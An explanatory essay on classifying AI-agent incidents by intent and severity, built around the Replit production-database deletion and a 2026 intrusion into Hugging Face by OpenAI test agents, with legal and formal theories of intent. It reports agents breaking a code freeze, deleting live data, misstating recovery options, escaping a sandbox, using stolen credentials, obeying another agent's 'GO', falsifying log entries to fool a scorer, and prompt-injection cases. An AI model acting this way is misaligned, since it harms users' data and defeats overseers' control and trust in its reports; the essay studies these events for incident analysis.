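# Attributing intent and severity when classifying incidents caused by AI agents

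## What is being classified and what the labels mean

Classifying an incident means deciding what kind of event took place and how serious it was, so that the right people respond and others can compare it with similar events. Hospitals, airlines and computer security teams have done this for decades, but AI agents make it harder. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a database or a command line, that takes many steps towards a task with little or no human approval of each step. It can delete a company's records or break into its servers when no person wanted that to happen. The usual labels for such an event (accident, misbehaviour, attack) each imply something about intent.

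The choice became urgent in 2026. Intrusions by AI agents came to light that summer, including one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a Guardian story about an Australian investigation that September into an OpenAI agent's hacking of a healthcare database. An older, smaller case is easier to analyze.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application on Replit. Replit is a browser-based service whose agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary English. According to the technology news site The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin posted about the project on X, at first with delight. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts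 that by the eighth day he was complaining of unrequested changes and made-up data. On the ninth day he announced that the agent had deleted his production database, the live database that holds an application's real records.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. A "code and action freeze" was in force, and the standing directive was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Both phrases appear in the agent's later messages, which Lemkin published and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) describes. In the same messages, the agent confirmed that it had run "npm run db:push" without asking. Developers commonly give that name to a script that updates a database's tables to match a program's code, so the command was not, on its face, an order to delete anything. The agent put the loss at 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 companies', and SaaStr gives the same figures.

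The number of times Lemkin had repeated the instruction is less certain than most retellings suggest. According to SaaStr's account, he gave eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) places his remark about the eleven warnings beside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Either way, the freeze was only an instruction that Replit's software did not enforce, and on 20 July Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. The preview and public versions of the application also shared a single database, so nothing separated the agent's experiments from the live data. SaaStr partly accepts the blame for this in its account, which says the team had never imagined that the two versions would share a database.

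When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not cover databases, and that the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Neither Lemkin nor Fortune says how many records came back, but nobody involved disputes that the data returned. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

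Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones, promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything, and gave the agent access to documentation it had lacked. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and, according to NDTV, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

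That promise matters because much of the public story rests on the agent's answers to its user. The Stack complained that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and it also questioned whether a project a few days old should be called "production". At least one of his questions was leading: he asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent's remark that it had "panicked" came in response to similar questions. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a framework for insurers, recommends reconstructing the case from logs, database state and backups instead of the agent's narrative. Wider evidence also supports this caution. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran thousands of trials in which small AI models worked on test databases. Agents that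 did damage failed to give a usable report at least a fifth of the time, usually because they ran out of allotted steps first. At least 4% of the reports they did write overlooked or denied the damage.

The agent deleted live data against an instruction and gave a false account of the chances of recovery, and the data was later recovered. Those facts are established, but it is unclear what information the agent was working from when it ran the command.

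### Accident, misbehaviour and attack

No standards body has defined these three words for AI agents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the field has no standardised system for classifying incidents of any kind. The definitions below are working definitions.

An accident is harm that no person intended and that the agent had no clear warning of in the information available to it. Part of the Replit case fits this definition, because nobody wanted the records deleted, the command was routine, and the agent was working in a development session that happened to have access to the live database.

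Misbehaviour is an agent acting beyond its authority when the information available to it showed, or should have shown, that it was doing so. Breaking the freeze meets this definition if the directive was in the text the agent was working from. In that case, the agent had no authority to run any command that changed the database, regardless of what it had been told about where the live data was stored.

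An attack is a hostile act against a system or person. Nobody has produced evidence of one here, but someone who saw only the results, a wiped database followed by a false assurance that recovery was impossible, might well suspect sabotage. That suspicion would be reasonable, because outsiders can hide harmful instructions in material that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent may then carry them out. Kaya and colleagues planted one such instruction in a customer-support note. On four of the database systems they tested, with the agent's permissions already restricted, deletions specified in the planted text accounted for between a third and a little over half of the original records lost. Other losses followed from ordinary requests, such as clearing out old test data, and the missing rows look the same in both cases.

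The word "attack" also needs a qualification each time it appears, because it can describe incidents in which no person intended harm. When someone plants an instruction for an agent to follow, that person intends the harm and uses the agent to cause it. But an agent may also break into a server because that looked like the quickest way to finish its task. The technique is still hostile, though there may be no person with hostile intent.

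Who needs to act depends on how the incident is labelled. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it into use and chooses its permissions, though one company may do both. In the Replit case, Anthropic had trained the models and Replit had deployed them, although *Incident 1152*, the entry on the case in the public AI Incident Database, lists Replit in both roles. If the deletion was an accident, it is mainly the deployer that needs to act, by isolating the live data and making backups easy to restore. If it was misbehaviour, the developer needs to act too, since a model that overrides a plain instruction in one product may do so in others. If it was an attack, security staff would need to look for an intruder, preserve evidence and warn other customers. The remedies Masad announced all concerned the platform around the model, which makes sense for an accident but doesn't explain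 why the agent did not follow the instruction.

Other deletions are easier to label. Kaya and colleagues describe an agent that was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and ran a "destroy" command using an out-of-date record of which systems existed, which deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. On that short description, it looks like an accident. Two months later, an agent at the company PocketOS hit a credential problem during a task in a test environment, found an overly powerful access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. This case is much closer to misbehaviour because nobody had given the agent that token for the task.

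A third, harder example comes from *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), in which an agent called OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta who had told it to wait for approval. According to the director, the agent had summarised its conversation history to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. If so, she had given a clear order, but the agent no longer had it when it acted. Under the working definitions, the deletion then leans towards accident, unless other information available to the agent should have prompted it to ask, and the fault lies with whoever designed the summarising step. This result follows from tying the label to the information the agent had when it acted, though many people will find it odd. Tying the label to whatever the user once said would count an agent as disobedient for breaking an instruction it no longer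 had.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

All of these events are incidents, meaning that an AI system's behaviour contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because something stopped it or by chance. If Replit's platform had refused the agent's command, the agent would still have disobeyed its instruction, but the event would have been a near miss. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. The shared database was a hazard from the day Lemkin's project began.

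The Replit deletion was an incident rather than a near miss, even though the data was restored, because the live database was gone for a time and its owner believed during that time that the loss was final. Official definitions and databases differ on what counts as an incident, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question of when a near miss becomes an incident among the field's open problems.

### The intent ladder

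Lawyers graded states of mind long before anyone worried about AI agents. The best-known modern scale has four levels and comes from the 1962 Model Penal Code of the American Law Institute, a body of US judges, lawyers and scholars. A human database administrator can act with any of the four states of mind.

Purpose is the highest level of fault, as when a dismissed administrator deletes the customer database to hurt the firm. Knowledge is the next level, as when an administrator wipes a server to free up space, aware that it holds a colleague's only copy of a project. He does not want her to lose it, but he is practically certain that she will. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason, as when an administrator suspects that an untested script may delete live records and runs it anyway. Negligence, the lowest level, means failing to see a risk that one should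 have seen, as when an administrator does not check which database he is connected to, though any careful colleague would. An administrator who did check, but was misled by a wrongly labelled server, does not fall under any of these levels.

The working definitions borrow from this scale without assuming that a language model has a mind. "Showed, or should have shown" reflects the scale's distinction between the higher levels, where the person is aware of something, and negligence, where the person should have been. But the test concerns the information the agent had, which investigators can often recover from records. They can check whether the text the agent had received included the words "no more changes" without settling the dispute over whether a model can want or know anything in the human sense.

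The ladder also applies to the people around the agent, who may be on different rungs. If an engineer negligently lets test sessions touch live data and the agent ignores an instruction during the same event, one label for the whole event cannot record both.

### Four questions inside one label

Much of the trouble comes from using a single word to describe what happened, who or what caused it, in what state of mind, and how bad it was. Calling an incident an "attack" suggests an attacker, a purpose and serious harm before anyone has checked the logs. "Accident" implies that nobody intended it and tends to make the damage sound smaller.

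Whether an event was hostile and whether it did harm are separate questions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares the Replit deletion with a demonstration from the month before, in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The demonstration used a hostile technique but caused no documented harm to customers, whereas the Replit deletion did real harm with no known adversary. The registry of 487 public records therefore has separate entries for who acted, how the event came to light and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. Of the 92 failures in which no adversary supplied the trigger, 87 did real harm. Who acted is often unclear, and the registry marks the agent's role as debatable in 113 records, almost a quarter of the total. State of mind is not among the registry's main labels.

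For Replit, the first question has a fairly good answer. The second has several, since the agent issued the command, the platform let it reach the live data, and nothing technical enforced the freeze. The third remains open, as the false statement about recovery shows. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin accused the agent of trying to cover up what it had done. Masad said the agent lacked the right internal documents, in which case it may have had no correct information to give. Lemkin allowed for both possibilities when he spoke to Fortune, and the agent's statement would have read the same whether it was deceiving him or guessing.

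The fourth question has two parts. Actual severity is how much harm occurred, and potential severity is how much could plausibly have occurred. The actual harm was modest, a temporary loss of data and some very bad hours for one small company. The potential harm was larger, because a user who trusted the agent might never have tried the rollback, and according to SaaStr's account this nearly happened. When asked to rate its own conduct, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an automatically generated entry in an OECD monitor, records "permanent data loss", which is wrong because Lemkin got his data back.

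## Establishing what happened before choosing a label

An incident record can go wrong before anyone argues about intent, as the OECD monitor's entry on Replit shows. So the first step is to write down what happened without using any label. Six kinds of fact matter most:

- the instructions the agent received, word for word, from its operator, its user and any other agent;
- the permissions it held, and whether a person granted each one or the agent found it;
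- the safeguards that people had switched off or never installed;
- the actions the agent took, with times, including those that failed;
- the parties affected, including any who do not know it yet;
- how and when somebody detected the event, and which earlier warnings people missed.

An agent's instructions and permissions define what it was authorised to do, so investigators need them to tell misbehaviour from an accident. They also need to know which safeguards were on, because a model without its safeguards may behave quite differently from the commercial version. How the incident was detected affects the assessment of potential severity, since an incident that ended only by luck could have gone further.

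### Causes and the records that show them

These facts alone do not explain why an agent acted as it did. To find the causes, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the immediate error to the conditions on the day and the organisation's earlier decisions. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

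System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across tasks. They include its training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer attaches to every session) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code connecting the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as how someone worded it, which tools the agent had and what information it came across. Cognitive errors are visible failures in handling the task, which Ezell and colleagues divide into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use the word "cognitive" without assuming a human-like mind. These errors are closest to the harm in the causal chain, but system and contextual factors help produce them.

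Each group requires different records. For system factors, investigators need logs from the scaffolding, technical documentation and a history of changes to the model. For contextual factors, they need the user's prompts, the outside material the agent read, and details of each tool, including its version, access rights and errors. Cognitive errors show up mainly in the agent's actions and its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out its next step. Investigators may also want to re-run the system, which requires the same model version and settings.

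Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, the Copilot demonstration with the crafted email. Public documents showed that the email carried hidden instructions and that Copilot's filters missed them, but not whether Copilot mistook the instructions for its user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Under the working definitions, this distinction is close to the one between accident and misbehaviour, and investigators would need the logs and the reasoning trace to settle it.

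Ezell and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that a reasoning trace does not always reflect the process that produced the action. Companies also delete logs. At the time of that paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

### 16 July: an unknown attacker

The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how much an incident's label can change as facts emerge. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in to part of the company's production systems, "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Staff had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models. They used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

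Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both suggestions imply that someone wanted the break-in. Given what the company knew, it was right to call the event an "attack", meaning that the technique was hostile and, presumably, so was the person behind it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also treated the event as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

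However, the evidence supported only half of that label. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its servers, but only whoever ran the agents knew their instructions, permissions and safeguards. The hostile person was a reasonable inference that lasted four days.

OpenAI's later technical report gives the sequence of events. On 17 July OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led its security staff to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI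 discovered its responsibility by asking Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

### 21 July: models under test

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work. According to OpenAI, the models escaped their closed environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them.

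After this, the account no longer involved a hostile person. "Attack" still described the technique, but the agents' conduct could have been either an accident or misbehaviour, and the published facts were not enough to tell which. It could be considered an accident because OpenAI had asked the models to hack, had made them less likely to refuse, and had not published what their instructions said about outside systems. But OpenAI also wrote that the models had used stolen credentials and looked for secret information with which to "cheat" the test, which supported calling it misbehaviour.

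A log of commands is poor evidence of whether an agent knew its target was off limits. An agent that thought Hugging Face was part of the test would have run much the same commands as one that had plainly reasoned that the company was off limits. Some readers leaned towards the more innocent explanation. Two days after Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Willison's title called the attack accidental, and Adrien Carreira, who had helped to write the timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

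On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. The agents used two of those accounts only to read.

### 26 August: the agents' reasoning

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote it. The six facts come from these two reports.

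| Fact | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Break into an assigned target program through one specified flaw; any other route would fail the task |
| Permissions | Use of an internal service for installing software; no direct internet access and no authority over Hugging Face's systems |
| Safeguards absent | Filters against dangerous cyber work, the system prompts of OpenAI's products, automatic review of risky actions, monitoring of reasoning traces |
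| Actions | Escaped the test environment, ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories |
| Parties affected | Hugging Face and some of its users, OpenAI, a customer of the cloud company Modal, a user of a service OpenAI does not name |
| Detection | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI received its alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July |

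The incident involved far more agents than the phrase "an AI agent" had suggested. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board inside the software service, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they went from a foothold on one worker to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

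The reasoning traces mostly settled the question that the commands had left open. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A few agents declined to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to grant it.

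This is misbehaviour under the working definition. The information in front of the agents showed that they were exceeding their authority, and some of them wrote that they were, so the case does not have to depend on what they should have realised. This evidence rules out the reading that Fortune published in July.

METR also corrected the account of the motive. OpenAI said in July that the agents were looking for test solutions, and still says so in its technical report. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. They went into Hugging Face chiefly for clues about that scorer, which they were trying to fool. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour detected an interest in the scorer in 97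 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. The two motives overlap, and the label is the same under either, but an incident record that gives the purpose only as stealing answers would be incomplete.

Ezell and colleagues' framework helps separate an incident's label from its explanation. The cognitive errors were mostly failures of decision-making, since agents noted the limit and crossed it, but the agent that accepted "GO" also misunderstood who could authorise it. The main contextual factor was that some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. One system factor was training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing increased during a training run that contributed to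 the main model.

The record must also include what people did. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June staff investigated an alert, connected it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity took down the software service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The company says its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A record limited to the agents' conduct would leave out several chances to prevent the intrusion, although none of this changes the label for that conduct.

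### How much weight METR's findings can bear

METR described the limits of its investigation in detail. Its team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the text notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis and valued that use at about $400,000. It had no access to the main research model, which OpenAI had restricted, so it could not replay that model's decisions with altered evidence.

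The two August reports are not fully independent confirmations of each other. OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its report, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

A more serious limit is that METR gave much of the analysis of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one instance, an attacking agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message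 board had approved the change. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied.

METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contained false entries in which an agent had disguised what it was doing. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. The record was also incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board.

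These problems weaken some parts of the label more than others. The finding that a break-in took place by hostile means does not depend on METR, because Hugging Face and OpenAI, each investigating from its own side, found matching credentials and traces of the same accounts. It is also fairly well established that no person ordered the break-in, since METR's evidence indicates that nearly all the agents, if not all, started from ordinary ExploitGym tasks.

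The claim that the agents recognised the limits of their task needs more care. METR based it on automated scans of between 10 and 30 transcripts, drawn at random from an early set of about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This evidence is enough to say that the agents often recognised those limits and to call the episode as a whole misbehaviour, but not to record that 700 agents knowingly broke into Hugging Face.

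The finding is stronger than the list of limits might suggest, for two reasons. First, METR's main worry was that its analysis agents were too charitable, which would make them more likely to overlook signs of awareness than to invent them. Second, the agents that tampered with the record of their actions showed little tendency to alter their reasoning, which is where the evidence for misbehaviour comes from.

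### One incident or several

A classifier still has to decide how many incidents to record. The OECD definition that Ezell and colleagues use covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" leading to harm, so it permits but does not require a single entry for the whole affair.

Hugging Face's timeline, as extracted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 "attacker actions", grouped into some 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half of those days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions for 9 July, the day before agents found the credentials they later used against Hugging Face. More than a fifth of the actions were therefore preparation.

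OpenAI used causes to set the boundaries of the incident. It treats the 26 May episode, in which agents in another research workload used exposed Hugging Face credentials, as separate, and describes the takeover of its software service from 26 June as a preceding event. It also separates the intrusion into its own systems, which continued until 19 July, reasoning that this contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in. But there was influence in the other direction too, because on 19 July agents running a different model regained administrator access to the software service with key material that the earlier activity had left behind. The incident lasted two and a half days or more than two months, depending on where one draws its boundaries.

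The same events can produce very different statistics depending on which agents are counted. About 700 agents joined the attack out of tens of thousands launched, which is a few per cent at most. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined. A developer could accurately quote the lower figure, and a critic the higher one. The 700 cases are also not independent failures, because the agents shared discoveries and gave one another assignments. The number is therefore better evidence of how quickly the behaviour spread than of how often an isolated agent would start it.

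Totals across the field are just as sensitive to how incidents are counted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Counting every participating agent separately would give this one affair about sixteen times as many incidents as that entire list. Counting by affected party would inflate the total less but distort averages, because an account that agents only read would carry the same weight as the breach of Hugging Face. It would also penalise a company for investigating thoroughly, since each newly discovered victim would add an incident to its total.

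A workable rule is to define what counts as one incident before counting, and to publish that definition with the figures. One record can cover a connected chain of events, with a linked entry for each affected party and separate fields for agents, actions and dates. The July break-in would then be one incident with several victims, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems would be a second, linked incident. Anyone who prefers to merge or split the incidents could do so from the same record.

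## Deciding whose intent counts

Once investigators have established the facts and decided what counts as one incident, they can ask who, if anyone, meant harm. An agent works among several parties: outsiders who can plant text for it to read, the user, the deployer and the developer. Each may have had a different state of mind, so it helps to consider them separately and leave the agent until last.

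### The questions in order

| Question | Label if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Did an outsider manipulate the agent? | Attack, meant by the outsider |
| Did the user ask for the harm? | Attack, meant by the user |
| Did the developer or deployer foresee the risk and accept it without good reason? | Recklessness by that organisation |
| If not, did it skip checks that a careful organisation would have made? | Negligence by that organisation |
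| Did the agent exceed its authority when its information showed, or should have shown, the limit? | Misbehaviour |
| Did the harm come without clear warning to the agent, and without anyone seeking it? | Accident |

The order matters because planted text can replace the user's instructions, and nobody can judge whether an agent exceeded its authority without first knowing what authority people gave it.

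The search for an outsider starts with what the agent read, including emails and web pages. Ezell and colleagues point out that someone can also hide instructions in the descriptions that come with an agent's tools. If the agent followed planted instructions, the event is an attack and the intent belongs to whoever planted them. A misleading message from another agent is different. The "GO" that one agent accepted during the Hugging Face intrusion came from another agent on the same test, so it helps explain the conduct but is not evidence of a hostile person.

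A user who asks for the harm is also an attacker, with the agent as the instrument. Hoffmann (2025) calls this misuse in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She separates it from harm by design, where the developer builds the system to do damage, because the two require remedies aimed at different parties. A user can also ask for a hostile technique without asking for harm. For example, OpenAI told its agents to break into a test program, but did not tell them to break into Hugging Face.

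Judging the intent of a developer or deployer depends on what they knew beforehand and what they did about it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) look for recklessness in the decision to deploy an agent rather than in the moment of harm, so a company can be reckless without foreseeing the particular accident. They add that, under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts may treat a company that deliberately avoids testing its agent as if it had known the risk.

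Knowing that agents sometimes go wrong is not enough to make a deployment reckless, because everyone who deploys an agent knows this and every deployment would then be reckless. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, quotes the legal writers Smith and Hogan, who say that a surgeon foresees that an operation may kill the patient but is reckless only if the risk was unjustifiable. A classifier therefore needs to record both the warning and the reason for going ahead. The alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June was a warning, but it does not establish that they foresaw an intrusion into another company, or that they had no good reason to continue.

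Recklessness and negligence describe the organisation's conduct. The event itself may still be an accident.

A broadly worded task gives an agent more authority. An agent told to "optimize pricing" has more discretion than one told to change a single price. Gervais and Nay argue that under US agency law, a company that delegates broadly bears the risk of how its agent uses that discretion. A vague mandate therefore makes it harder to establish that the agent misbehaved, but easier to hold the deployer responsible.

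An agent may also stay within its authority but ignore a clear warning that its next step will do damage. The working definitions of accident and misbehaviour do not quite cover this. Permission to do a task seldom includes permission to do obvious damage, so the incident will usually count as misbehaviour. If the user or deployer knowingly accepted the damage beforehand, the fault is theirs.

A classifier should ask every question, even after answering yes to one. Suppose a shop lets its support agent delete customer accounts, although its own engineers have warned that hidden instructions could trigger mass deletions. The agent's standing instructions require a manager's approval for every deletion. A customer sends a message containing a hidden instruction to delete fifty accounts, and the agent obeys without seeking approval. The customer has carried out an attack, the shop was probably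 reckless, and the agent misbehaved because it broke a rule in its own instructions. A classifier who stopped at "attack" would send security staff after the customer and leave the agent's permission to delete accounts in place.

Often there will be too little evidence to establish intent. Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, since outsiders rarely see how a company reached its decisions. She is open about this and accepts that intent is a spectrum. But the rule favours companies that disclose little, and it makes unintentional harm look more common in the totals. "Not established" is a better entry than "unintentional" when nobody has seen the records.

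### Only people have intentions

The intent ladder is enough to answer the questions about people. The test of information and authority lets us assess the agent without using the word "intent", but readers of an incident report will still want to know whether the agent meant to do what it did.

The simplest answer is that software has no intentions, so only people's states of mind count. The best argument for this is that an agent cannot be held responsible by making it pay compensation or go to prison, and a report that gives it a motive draws attention away from whoever chose its permissions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, insist that human beings are "always the real parties in interest", because some people deploy a technology and others live with its effects. Gervais and Nay summarise a further reason from the philosopher John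 Searle, that any meaning in a computer's states comes from its human designers.

Sometimes no person intended what an agent did. If only human intent counts, the Hugging Face intrusion belongs in the same category as a disk failure, since nobody intended either. But the agents selected a target and used stolen credentials to reach it, and an investigator needs some way to record that.

Gervais and Nay also argue that the law has never depended on a private mental state. In 1954 a Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm, although he said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge to them. On this view, it matters little whether an agent's purposes are originally its own.

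In 50 trials, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a small web server while files, permissions and settings failed. The agent changed its methods but never switched to a different goal. This is modest support, because it comes from a single programming task and an agent that persists may just be doing what its user asked. Gervais and Nay argue that deployers should now expect this persistence, which affects what they can claim not to have foreseen. They do not conclude that a machine can have a guilty mind.

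### Judging conduct by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin agree that programs lack intentions, but they do not think this should limit anyone's liability. They want the law to use objective standards, and they describe two ways to do so. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can set intention aside and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. If a human professional would owe a client a higher duty than reasonable care, a company that uses a program for the same work would owe that duty too.

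Their best argument starts from why the law examines states of mind, which is often to protect freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a person who made threats online understood that the threats would frighten people, partly so that fear of prosecution would not silence lawful speech. Programs have no such freedom to protect, and a company should not owe less care because it has replaced an employee with an agent. The approach is also practical, since outsiders can examine conduct and precautions without access to the model's internals.

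For classifying incidents, however, an objective standard discards information. Suppose two agents each delete a live database. One was misled by a wrongly labelled server, while the other wrote that it had no permission and went ahead anyway. The two deployers may be equally liable, but relabelling the server fixes only the first problem, because the second lies in the model. Presuming that both agents intended the loss would hide this difference.

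Ayres and Balkin's standard suits the questions about developers and deployers well, but it does little to explain why an agent acted as it did. This is only a minor criticism, because they were designing rules for liability, which they worked out for defamation and copyright.

### Defining intention by behaviour

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention without making claims about consciousness. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts with a causal model, a set of equations for how actions lead to outcomes. It adds the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its utility, a number for how good each overall result is for the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

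Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this account and correct some of its results. Under the earlier definition, for example, an agent could intend an outcome that it had no power to influence. In their simplest version, an agent that chose action *a* intended outcome *o* if there is some alternative *b* such that

U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*, with *o* guaranteed),

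where U is expected utility. Once the outcome is certain anyway, the agent has no reason left to prefer what it did. When an agent acts for several reasons at once, the analyst guarantees several outcomes together, but only the smallest set that removes the preference. Otherwise irrelevant side effects would count as intended.

For example, suppose an agent needs disk space to run a job, so it deletes an old folder. This frees the space but also destroys a customer's only backup. If the finished job is worth 10 to the agent and the effort of deleting subtracts 1, deleting scores 9 and leaving the folder alone scores 0.

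If the space were certain to become free whatever the agent did, leaving the folder alone would score 10, which beats 9, so the agent intended to free the space. If the backup were certain to disappear, leaving the folder alone would still score 0 and the agent would still prefer to delete it, so losing the backup was a side effect. Ward and colleagues reach the same result for a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car with it.

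The result would be the same if the agent had written, just before deleting, that the folder held the customer's only backup. Lawyers would say that a person who did that acted with knowledge, the second rung of the intent ladder. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only what they call direct intent and excludes side effects that are almost certain. "Not intended" in this technical sense is therefore no excuse, and a classifier has to record separately what the agent knew.

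Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate blame from intention for a similar reason. They measure blameworthiness by how much the agent believed its action raised the probability of the harm compared with an alternative, and they lower the score if the alternative would have had serious drawbacks. An agent that knew about the backup raised the chance of losing it from 0 to 1, so it gets the maximum score for a loss it did not intend, unless waiting would have had serious drawbacks.

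These definitions also treat the steps towards a goal as intended, which matters for the Hugging Face case. Adrien Carreira said the agent was not trying to break things, and that may be true of the damage. But if the agents broke in to get clues about the automatic scorer, they intended the break-in as a means to that end. One could test this by giving an agent the clues in advance and seeing whether it still attacked.

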